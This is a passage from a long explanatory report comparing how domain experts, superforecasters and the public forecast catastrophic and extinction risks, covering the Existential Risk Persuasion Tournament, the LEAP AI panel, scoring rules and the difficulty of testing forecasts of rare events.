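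The evidence is also thin because India, Pakistan and North Korea supply every case of proliferation, so the 126 comparisons in the analysis (42 forecasts at three horizons) are far from independent. Participants spent about a minute on each country, using a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also picked questions that they thought were neither trivial nor hopeless to predict. However, the specialists kept their lead when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and even when they added Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya. By extending the trend in the scores, the researchers project that proliferation experts forecasting a hundred years ahead would still beat someone who always says 50%. That standard isn't demanding for rare events, because someone who always says "no" would beat it too.

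The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, the closest any of these questions comes to a global catastrophe. Proliferation experts gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but with a single outcome to score, this was simply because they gave lower probabilities. Had an attack occurred before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better, and readers would now draw the opposite conclusion. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the true risk could have been as high as 5% a year. At that rate, the chance of 25 years without an attack would still have been about 28%.

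Over longer periods the two groups hardly differed, putting the risk at 29% and 30% over fifty years and at 40% and 42% over a hundred. Answers differed more by belief about nuclear deterrence. People who thought it fragile considered war much more likely than people who thought it robust, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.77 depending on the horizon. Specialists were no more likely than the others to hold either view.

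### Reputation, information and practice

In two studies, reputation was a poor guide to experts' accuracy, though outsiders usually rely on it to choose a specialist. Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked specialists to predict how well they and their colleagues would answer sets of questions, then had them answer the questions. The specialists largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings poorly predicted who did. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics to forecast how 15 incentives would affect people's effort at a simple task, and compared their forecasts with those of students and an online sample. As a group, the academics estimated the size of the effects more accurately than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives. Citations and academic rank did not predict accuracy.

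The experts the public hears from most may be the ones whose confidence it should discount. Recchia and colleagues report that Tetlock's team found that experts who advised governments or gave media interviews more often were also more overconfident. This could be because bold claims attract journalists or because bold people seek journalists out.

Knowing more about a case can raise an expert's confidence without improving accuracy. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a real patient's life story in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and said how confident they were. From the first part to the last, average accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, where guessing would score 20%, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

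Experts are not always overconfident, though. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 forecasts from real intelligence reports, in which the analysts were, if anything, underconfident. Having to answer to superiors for their mistakes may have made them cautious.

Many writers on risk had assumed that experts judge dangers more accurately than laypeople. Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed nine studies in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* and found little evidence for this. Much of the earlier work had compared small groups that also differed in age, sex and education, and had seldom checked their judgements against a known answer. Rowe and Wright concluded that nobody had properly shown experts to be more accurate, which is a weaker claim than saying they are not. The COVID-19 survey has since provided one of the missing tests, and the experts in it were more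 accurate than the laypeople.

People with forecasting practice are stronger competition for experts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the tournament that identified the superforecasters, which an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its questions concerned events a month to a year ahead, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, but neither condition holds for extinction by 2100.

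*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, reports that amateurs in the Good Judgment Project and professional intelligence analysts performed about equally well when both groups' forecasts came from prediction markets. The popular claim that superforecasters beat the analysts by 30% is misleading because it compares the project's best method of combining forecasts with the analysts' small internal prediction market. Matching analysts who had access to secret information is still remarkable, but it gives less reason to think that generalists outclass specialists. The review also points out that chosen "top forecasters" were not uniformly good. In one tournament, another team's relative score was four times better than theirs.

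Results for epidemics are mixed. Recchia and colleagues report that practised forecasters on the platform Metaculus appear to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. But when both groups forecast in early May 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, the experts' median of 256,000 was closer to the eventual 379,705 than Metaculus's 197,000. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) reviews studies comparing human forecasters with mathematical models. Humans tended to do better on the number of cases, while the combined models did better on COVID-19 deaths. These results were the same when only forecasts from self-declared experts were included, so expertise does not seem to explain them.

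### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions under which experienced people can trust their intuitions. The environment must be regular enough for present cues to indicate what will happen, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An environment can be regular enough even when chance plays a part. A poker player never knows the next card, but over thousands of hands a good player learns the odds and how opponents behave. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a physician who felt patients' tongues to check his hunch that they were about to develop typhoid. He was often right because he didn't wash his hands and was infecting the patients.

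Shanteau reached similar conclusions by comparing professions. On his list, weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters tend to perform well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and stockbrokers tend to perform badly. Experts in the successful professions mostly judge things that stay fairly constant, and they make similar decisions repeatedly. They can break problems into parts and often have formal aids such as models. Those in the less successful professions mostly predict what people will do.

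By these standards, specialists on existential risk are in a poor position when they estimate the chance of extinction.

- **Regularity** varies by threat, and is best for asteroid impacts.
- **Repetition** is absent, because extinction can happen only once. Specialists can study smaller disasters and near misses, but those may have different causes.
- **Prompt feedback** is also absent. Most people who forecast extinction by 2100 will not live to see the answer, and a safe year tells them very little. A forecaster who believes the annual risk is 0.1% and one who believes it is 0.01% will both expect to see nothing for decades.
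- **Honest feedback** is doubtful too. A warning that prompts a government to act can make itself look foolish. A false alarm can look wise if people credit the warning for a disaster that was never going to happen.
- **Decomposition and formal aids** are the best of the conditions. Researchers can split most scenarios into steps and test models of some steps, though not of the whole chain.

The proliferation experts complicate this verdict, because they lacked prompt feedback as well. Only a handful of states had ever built nuclear weapons, and a specialist who made a 25-year forecast in 1988 didn't learn the result until 2013. Their success cannot have come from practice at this task. More likely they knew what a weapons programme requires and which states were trying to meet those requirements. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that someone could reproduce most of their forecasts by answering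 a few questions: whether the state has an active programme, whether its leaders believe its existence is under threat, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions or air strikes could stop it.

So people can forecast well without much feedback if they understand what has to happen first. This may help with some existential risks. A biologist, for example, can say what a group would need in order to make a particular pathogen, and can notice when the equipment becomes cheap. Specialists in AI risk have no agreed list of steps to watch for, because how AI would cause a catastrophe is in dispute. If they agreed on a list, and the early steps proved easy to observe, their forecasts would deserve more trust.

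The size of specialists' lead also depends on whom they are compared with. In the COVID-19 survey, they were far more accurate than ordinary laypeople on technical quantities but only modestly more accurate on the final death toll. Specialists made about 40% less error than educated generalists on proliferation but no less on borders, and Tetlock's original experts were almost no more accurate inside their own field than outside it. Specialists have often done no better than statistical rules and practised forecasters, and sometimes worse. A specialist therefore deserves more weight than a layperson on most questions about how a catastrophe could unfold. On questions like what governments and companies will choose to do over the next seventy years, well-read generalists have so far done about as well as specialists.

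## What specialists, superforecasters and the public predicted, and how they scored

Unlike participants in the studies of elections and epidemics, specialists and superforecasters in the XPT answered direct questions about extinction. They also answered short-term questions on AI, energy and weapons, so that the organisers could check within a few years who had forecast well.

### How the tournament worked

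Of the 80 specialists, 32 studied AI, 12 biological threats, 12 nuclear weapons, 9 climate change and 15 existential risk in general. The other 89 participants were superforecasters. (Hadshar swaps the two totals in the text, but the tables list answers from 88 superforecasters, so the larger number must be theirs.) Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, according to the full report, as quoted by a reader beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

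Someone can publish on the dangers of AI without knowing how AI systems work. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote afterward that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he dealt with. *The Extinction Tournament*, which quotes him at length, treats this as a reason to discount the result. But McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants, and he was judging his own knowledge as well as theirs.

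The tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, worked in teams, and could revise their answers after seeing others' views. The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for good written arguments. They could not wait for outcomes after 2030, so they used reciprocal scoring for those forecasts. Each participant predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest earned the most. The organisers hoped that people who can predict other careful forecasters' conclusions are also good at judging the question itself. Hadshar reports some evidence that this skill correlates with short-range accuracy, but nobody knows whether it correlates with accuracy over eighty years.

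Taking part required far more effort than answering an ordinary survey. One participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for teammates to respond. McCluskey thought the organisers asked too many questions, 59 in all, for people to give each enough attention. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters, so the experts' medians depend heavily on which experts stayed.

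### What each group predicted

The table shows median forecasts for 2100 from the end of the tournament. "Domain experts" are AI specialists in the AI rows and nuclear specialists in the nuclear rows.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
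| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the AI figures from Hadshar, and the nuclear catastrophe figures from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The experts' 0.55% for nuclear extinction comes from a reader of the full report, who posted it beneath the announcement.

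In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the institute says, but in ratios they disagreed about nuclear extinction almost as much as about extinction from AI.

Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives a rough idea of where the groups disagree. The nuclear specialists' figures imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 15 would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' imply one in 54. The two groups differ only by a factor of two on how likely such a catastrophe is, but by more on whether anyone would survive it, which presumably depends on how badly the smoke would damage agriculture. For AI, the specialists' figures imply that about one catastrophe in four would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' imply one in six. The groups nearly agree on how likely an AI catastrophe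 is to end in extinction, and disagree mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

Knowledge of nuclear weapons does not seem to explain why the nuclear specialists gave higher figures than the superforecasters. Experts from other fields also put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, and general existential risk researchers put it at 7.24%. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for one threat tended to do so for the others. This could mean that people apply a general sense of how dangerous the world is to every question. A more charitable explanation is that the threats depend on a common factor, such as whether governments would respond competently, and that people's views on that factor affect all their estimates.

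In the institute's separate survey, the 478 college graduates who answered put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 4%, compared with 1% among nuclear specialists and 0.5% among superforecasters. For 2050, the figures were 6%, 3.4% and 1.83%. The second period is about three and a half times as long as the first, and the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates rose roughly in proportion, but the graduates' rose only by half. If the annual risk were constant, a 4% chance by 2030 would mean about 13% by 2050. The graduates may have thought that most of the danger lay in the next few years, which would have been understandable in the year Russia invaded Ukraine. More likely, many of them reported how worried they were and paid little attention to the date.

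### Timing and the assumption of advanced AI

The AI specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ by a smaller ratio over longer periods. The specialists put the chance by 2030 at 0.35%, 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. The ratio is about seven for the period to 2050 and below six for the period to 2100. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could become dangerous.

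Hadshar reports a follow-up survey that seems to support this reading. Participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly cheap AI that can replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The tournament had asked about extinction caused by AI, but the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction and named no cause. The medians for extinction from any cause in the main tournament were already 1% and 6%, with no assumption about AGI. The assumption may therefore have changed people's minds much less than the fourfold rise suggests. The answers for 2200 are more informative, because they used the same wording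 with a later date. The superforecasters went up to 3%, while the specialists went up only to 7%. On this evidence the superforecasters expect a slower danger than the specialists do, and with another century to run the two groups are not far apart. (Only 23 AI specialists answered, so a few people could have moved their median.)

Participants who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. The 16 superforecasters in their group's top fifth put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. The five AI specialists in their group's top fifth put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI specialists as a whole. If predicting other people's answers well indicates good judgement about the distant future, this is a reason to favour the low figures. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than specialists overall because they were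 better at predicting one another, and that they were no better at predicting the specialists. Superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may just know their friends' opinions.

Users of Metaculus, a platform with a good forecasting record, gave higher estimates than the superforecasters. *The Extinction Tournament* compares the two groups' forecasts for a similarly defined global catastrophe. In summer 2022, the superforecasters gave 9% and Metaculus users gave 30%. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Metaculus users gave 38%, and their estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI had risen from 6% to 15%. According to the same essay, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few tournament participants in May 2023, and most of them kept their old forecasts. Alexander suspects that Metaculus attracts people who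 already worry about existential risk. He may be right, but a person who wants to defer to good forecasters still has to decide which ones.

### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They concerned AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. (McCluskey counts 59 questions in total, presumably by treating a question with several dates as one.) The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and reports them in full in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

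Superforecasters and specialists answering in their own domains were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a person 0.18 standard deviations above the median is more accurate than about 57% of participants.

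The educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which corresponds to the 3rd percentile, or about sixth from last in a tournament of 169 people.

Subject knowledge may still be useful even though specialists and superforecasters scored equally. The participants had spent months giving one another reasons, and a superforecaster who knew nothing about carbon capture could learn the basics from a specialist on the team or from a morning's reading. The result suggests that the specialist knowledge that helps with short-range questions is fairly easy to pass on. It is weaker evidence of how the superforecasters would have done without access to the specialists' work.

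Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules that require no judgement: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the recent trend will continue. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Such questions favour people who expect little change. The rules are a useful check on dramatic forecasts, but they don't help estimate the risk of extinction, because a forecaster who always predicts that humanity will survive gets a perfect score every year before an extinction.

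On short-range questions, combining forecasts from many specialists or many superforecasters improved accuracy much more than choosing one group over the other. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a difference more than five times the gap between the groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat assuming no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend.

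The organisers had hoped that short-range scores would also indicate whose estimates of existential risk to believe. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' forecasts for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these forecasts were all close to zero, so the most accurate people were about as worried as the rest. Neither superforecasters nor specialists can therefore cite the tournament's better forecasters as support for their own view of extinction risk.

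A correlation near zero is weaker evidence than it may seem that forecasting skill is unrelated to views about extinction. The participants were mostly good forecasters with similar scores, and the effect of skill is hard to detect among people who have nearly the same amount of it. (Height does little to predict which professional basketball players score most, although it matters a great deal in the general population.) The scores also rest on 38 questions, several of which depended on the same developments, so luck must account for part of each person's ranking. This would make any real relationship harder to detect.

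### Did the specialists know more about AI?

Despite the overall tie, the groups differed on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The last row covers gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

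| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but on each of the four measures the specialists gave the true outcome two to four times as much probability as the other group did. These results are not independent, because large language models improved faster than most people expected, which raised the scores on all four measures. If the results were independent, they would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios, but if they amount to one surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1. The true strength of the evidence lies between these figures, probably nearer the lower one.

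The specialists' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists 0.60 million.

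In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did, so they scored better where change was fast and worse where it was slow. Someone without specialist knowledge could have produced the same pattern by assuming that new technology always advances quickly. Specialists may come to assume this by working on a technology, or they may have chosen their field because they already believed it.

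The AI forecasts do little to show whether the specialists had relevant knowledge or just expected more progress in general. Both groups thought the QuALITY result the most likely of the four and Olympiad gold the least likely, so the specialists showed no obvious skill at predicting which would come first. They were more optimistic about all four, which fits a general expectation of progress but could also reflect knowledge of the field. By 2022 AI researchers had good evidence that larger models trained on more data tended to improve at many tasks at once, and someone who understood this would have raised every forecast. McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, a sensible suspicion about new technologies that turned out to be wrong in this case.

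The hydrogen forecasts are not evidence against the AI specialists either. The domain experts on energy were a different and much smaller group, since only nine participants specialised in climate. Enthusiasm might have misled them while the AI specialists were drawing on knowledge.

A better test would use AI questions on which progress turned out to be slow. People who merely expected rapid change would have predicted too much progress on those questions, while specialists who understood the field would have predicted less. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and includes some suitable ones. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which the domain experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Others concern the share of American output that comes from software and how many people in rich countries are still in the labour force.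 AI could do extremely well on benchmarks and hardly affect either by 2030.

In the meantime, the AI results justify trusting AI specialists somewhat more on how quickly capabilities will improve, but they give much less support to the specialists' estimates of extinction. The superforecasters could be right that a very capable AI would not kill everyone even if they were wrong about mathematics scores. Rapid AI progress is only the first step in the argument for catastrophe, and *The Extinction Tournament* points out that most participants in both groups already expected AGI by 2100.

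### Why the graduates scored so badly

The superforecasters were not specialists in these subjects, but they scored as well as the people who were. The public's lack of specialist training therefore does not by itself explain its poor scores.

The graduates differed from the participants in several other ways. They answered a survey, while the participants had months to think, teammates to correct them and money to win. Superforecasters also had long practice at forecasting. The participants had volunteered for a demanding tournament, so they probably already cared more about the questions. The scores can't show how much each difference mattered, because every group with more time and incentive also had more practice or knowledge.

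The simple rule of assuming no change scored at least as well as the typical participant, so it must have done far better than the typical graduate. A graduate who had followed it throughout would have finished in the top half of the tournament without understanding hydrogen or uranium enrichment. Much of the graduates' shortfall must therefore have come from giving too much probability to rare events or expecting quantities to change too much. Their 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 suggests the first error, and the effect of the answer scale on their extinction estimates shows how unsure they were about small probabilities.

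Even predicting no change takes some knowledge. To predict that the price of green hydrogen will stay the same, a person has to know the current price, which few people could guess within a factor of three. An hour of research would be enough to find it. The participants had the time and a reason to look things up, but people filling in a survey generally don't. So ignorance and lack of effort partly overlap as explanations, since people who make an effort can learn what they don't know.

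No one has yet tested how intelligent people from unrelated fields would do if they took part in the whole tournament on the same terms. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested recruiting academics and doctoral students who work on other subjects. If they did as well as the specialists, that would mean the public did worse mostly because of differences in time and motivation. If they still did badly, prior knowledge or forecasting practice would matter more. Until someone runs that study, the scores show that careful specialists and superforecasters are much more reliable than people answering a survey, but not that studying existential risk made the specialists more reliable.

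### What the same groups expected in 2026

The XPT forecasts date from October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts (AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists), superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP covers only AI, but it asks all three groups the same questions and repeats some of them later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth, which ran from 19 May to 10 June.

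| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI can do 8-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |
| Major harm event caused by AI by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The first two rows use a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the longest tasks that an AI system completes with 80% success. The third row shows the share of each group that expected a somewhat or very positive effect, and the other rows show medians.

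Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do, the reverse of 2022. The panels contain different people, so the reversal need not mean that anyone changed their mind. But LEAP also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, closing about half the gap between the two groups. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

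Good forecasters should respond this way when events go against them, so it counts in the superforecasters' favour even though their early forecasts were worse. It also makes old disagreements a poor guide to current ones. For example, the superforecasters of 2022 were sceptical about AI progress, but superforecasters on the newer panel no longer hold that view.

All three groups may still be expecting too little progress. At the start of the eighth wave, the longest task on METR's measure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was already out of date, and the other two groups' forecasts were only about 20 minutes higher, with more than seven months of the year left.

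As with the graduates' forecasts of nuclear war, the public's answers for different dates do not seem to come from a single idea of how fast things change. The public expected a rise from 1.5 to 3 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes fewer than one and a half further doublings, yet the public's median date for that was 2037, more than ten years later. Experts and superforecasters also expected a slowdown, but a much milder one.

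The ninth wave included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters gave the highest probability and the public by far the lowest. In 2022 the graduates had given higher figures than superforecasters for nuclear catastrophe and for extinction, so the public is not always more fearful than careful forecasters. The difference may partly be because people who are unsure avoid extreme answers, and so overestimate rare disasters and underestimate likely ones. That alone would have pulled the public's answer toward 50%, not down to 35%, so they probably also doubted that AI would soon be capable enough to do so much harm. Still, fewer than half of them expected AI to be good for the country.

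The same result shows that superforecasters are not sceptical about every kind of AI risk. They think a disaster with 50 deaths is more likely than not, but in 2022 they thought one with 800 million deaths very unlikely. Some of the panel's respondents explained the difference by saying they expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments into protective action before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

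The institute reports the experts' median forecasts for a catastrophe on that scale under two assumptions about AI progress. If progress is slow up to 2030, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. With rapid progress, the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% with slow progress.

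The AI specialists in the XPT gave a 12% chance to nearly the same event by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The LEAP experts' figure is lower even in the scenario that alarms them most, although they answered after almost four years in which AI progressed faster than the XPT specialists had expected. The most likely reason is that the two panels define expertise differently. The XPT looked for people who had published on catastrophic risks, while LEAP includes economists and people in industry who may never have specialized in extinction.

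## Why judgements of rare events are hard to test

Waiting until 2100 would do little to show whether the XPT's specialists or its superforecasters were right about extinction. Forecasts of a 1% and a 6% chance of extinction imply 99% and 94% chances of survival. If humanity survives, the strength of the evidence for the lower forecast over the higher one is the ratio of those survival probabilities, 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05. Someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible would then have 51% confidence in the lower one.

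Ratios from independent questions multiply, so evidence accumulates with each question. A ratio of 20 to 1 is a reasonable standard for fairly strong evidence. With forecasts of 1% and 6% on every question, reaching it takes ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.94) ≈ 57.8 questions, so 58 unrelated dangers would all have to fail to occur. With the median forecasts for extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%, it would take 113 such questions.

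Nobody can draw up such a list, because humanity faces only a handful of serious threats, and they are related. A great war, for example, could also make an engineered pandemic or a reckless race in AI more likely. Asking about each year separately doesn't help either. Annual forecasts that add up to 1% and 6% over the whole period produce 78 ratios, each barely above 1, which multiply to the same 1.05.

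Catastrophes short of extinction make a somewhat better test, partly because there would be survivors to observe the result. The specialists put the chance of one by 2100 at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 9%. If none happened, that would favour the superforecasters by 1.14 to 1, and it would take 24 independent results like that to reach the standard. If one did happen, that would favour the specialists by 2.2 to 1.

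### Nobody left to keep score

Extinction would be six times as likely under a 6% forecast as under a 1% forecast, but no one would be left to use that evidence. Suppose 1,000 inhabited worlds each face a 6% chance of extinction this century, and another 1,000 each face a 1% chance. An outside observer would see about 60 extinctions in the first group and 10 in the second, and could easily tell the groups apart. People on a surviving world would have seen one safe century, whichever group they belonged to. This is an observation selection effect, because the outcome determines whether anyone is there to observe it.

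The survivors can still reason that safe centuries are slightly more common in the second group, which gives the ratio of 1.05. But the only result they can ever observe on this question favours the optimist, even if the optimist is wrong. A community that ranks forecasters by their past results will therefore mark down the people who worried about extinction whenever it can rank them.

The historical record can also mislead, because of what Beard and colleagues call an "anthropic shadow" over disasters that would have prevented today's observers from existing. If one had happened, nobody would be here to find its traces, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Few estimates allow for this, but Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did so when they considered whether high-energy particle collisions could destroy a planet. If such collisions regularly destroyed planets in nature,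 most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, more than nine billion years after the Big Bang, and from this Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years. Their method works because it uses the date the Earth formed, and not just the fact that it survived.

The anthropic shadow doesn't hide near misses either, because people survive them. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid of a certain size that has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. There is about a 67% chance that a hundred years of records would contain no impact, so an estimate based only on impacts would probably be too low. Counting the asteroids that passed close by gives a better estimate. The impact rate can be calculated from the number of close passes using geometry. Ignoring gravity, an object that passes at random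 within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre has about a 1% chance of hitting it.

Near misses in nuclear crises cannot be converted this way into a probability of war. Historians can count the occasions when war seemed close, but they do not know whether one in three crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in war, or one in 300. Including near misses gives specialists more cases to study, but their judgements of how close each one came to war remain untested.

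### How the answer scale moves small probabilities

People's stated probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. When the Forecasting Research Institute switched from percentages to "1 in X" in its follow-up survey, the college graduates' median for human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and their median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Respondents to the follow-up also saw ten reference points before they answered, including the chances of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

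The second set of answers should not be treated as a correction of the first. It implies that humanity is less likely to die out this century than a particular baby is to become president, which few people who have read about nuclear winter or engineered viruses would accept. The graduates probably had no number in mind. They thought extinction was unlikely and looked for an answer that sounded unlikely on the scale they were given. Most percentages that people see in daily life lie between 5 and 95, while "1 in X" is used for much rarer events, such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning.

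The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. A proper experiment would have four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or odds) and examples (common or rare). Readers of the institute's announcement suggested parts of this design, such as writing the lightning risk as 0.0003%, or using odds for everyday chances, like 1 in 6 for the roll of a die.

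The institute compared the two formats only on the public. One of its staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most specialists had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the change of format lowered specialists' estimates by a factor of 750, a thousandth of the factor for the public, their 6% would become 1 in 12,500.

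*Thousands of AI Authors* gives some reason to expect that question wording affects estimates of tiny probabilities, since it shifted AI researchers' dates for full automation by decades. But estimating a date is a different task from estimating a tiny probability, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size.

Better methods have been slow to develop. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's plan for work after the tournament, lists how to elicit low probabilities as one of five topics for further study. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, Karger still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A sixfold gap between the estimates of two groups who answered on the same scale is therefore better evidence that the groups disagree than either estimate is of the actual risk.

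Interviewers can learn more from experts by discussing their answers with them. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished exercise in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. At first, many of them denied that it could happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be that destructive, asked for a basic reason why a disease could not be, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. By the end they had reached a fair degree of agreement, and the one person who still called it impossible now argued that public health services would always respond in time. (The experts refused to be quoted because they thought that merely discussing such events could damage their reputations.) A first answer of "impossible" may therefore mean only that an expert has never considered the question. But an interviewer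 who keeps asking why something can't happen may also persuade people that it is more likely than it is.

According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, an analysis of the individual forecasts, 13 out of 161 predictions put the risk at no more than about one in eight trillion, and a few were exactly zero, most of them from superforecasters. No evidence could justify a forecast of zero, which would commit the forecaster to ignoring any later warning. Those who gave zero presumably meant that the risk was too small to bother with.

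The Brier score, the usual scoring rule, gives forecasters little reason to be more careful. If the event doesn't happen, the scores of a forecaster who said 1 in a million and one who said 1% differ by 0.0001. If it does happen, they score 1.00 and 0.98, even though the first called it 10,000 times less likely. A logarithmic rule, which uses the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, would give them penalties of 13.8 and 4.6. Karger and colleagues list the choice of scoring rule, and of answer formats that let people express such fine distinctions, among the main problems for tournaments on existential risk.

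They also propose that forecasters practise on simulated worlds, where they could make judgements below 1% and learn the results. Simulation is attractive because real cases are so rare. A well-calibrated forecaster who says "1 in 1,000" on 10,000 unrelated questions should see about ten of the events happen, but nobody has made that many real forecasts of rare disasters. Ordinary calibration training takes only a few hours, as Beard and colleagues note, but few people who publish estimates of existential risk report having done it.

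### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

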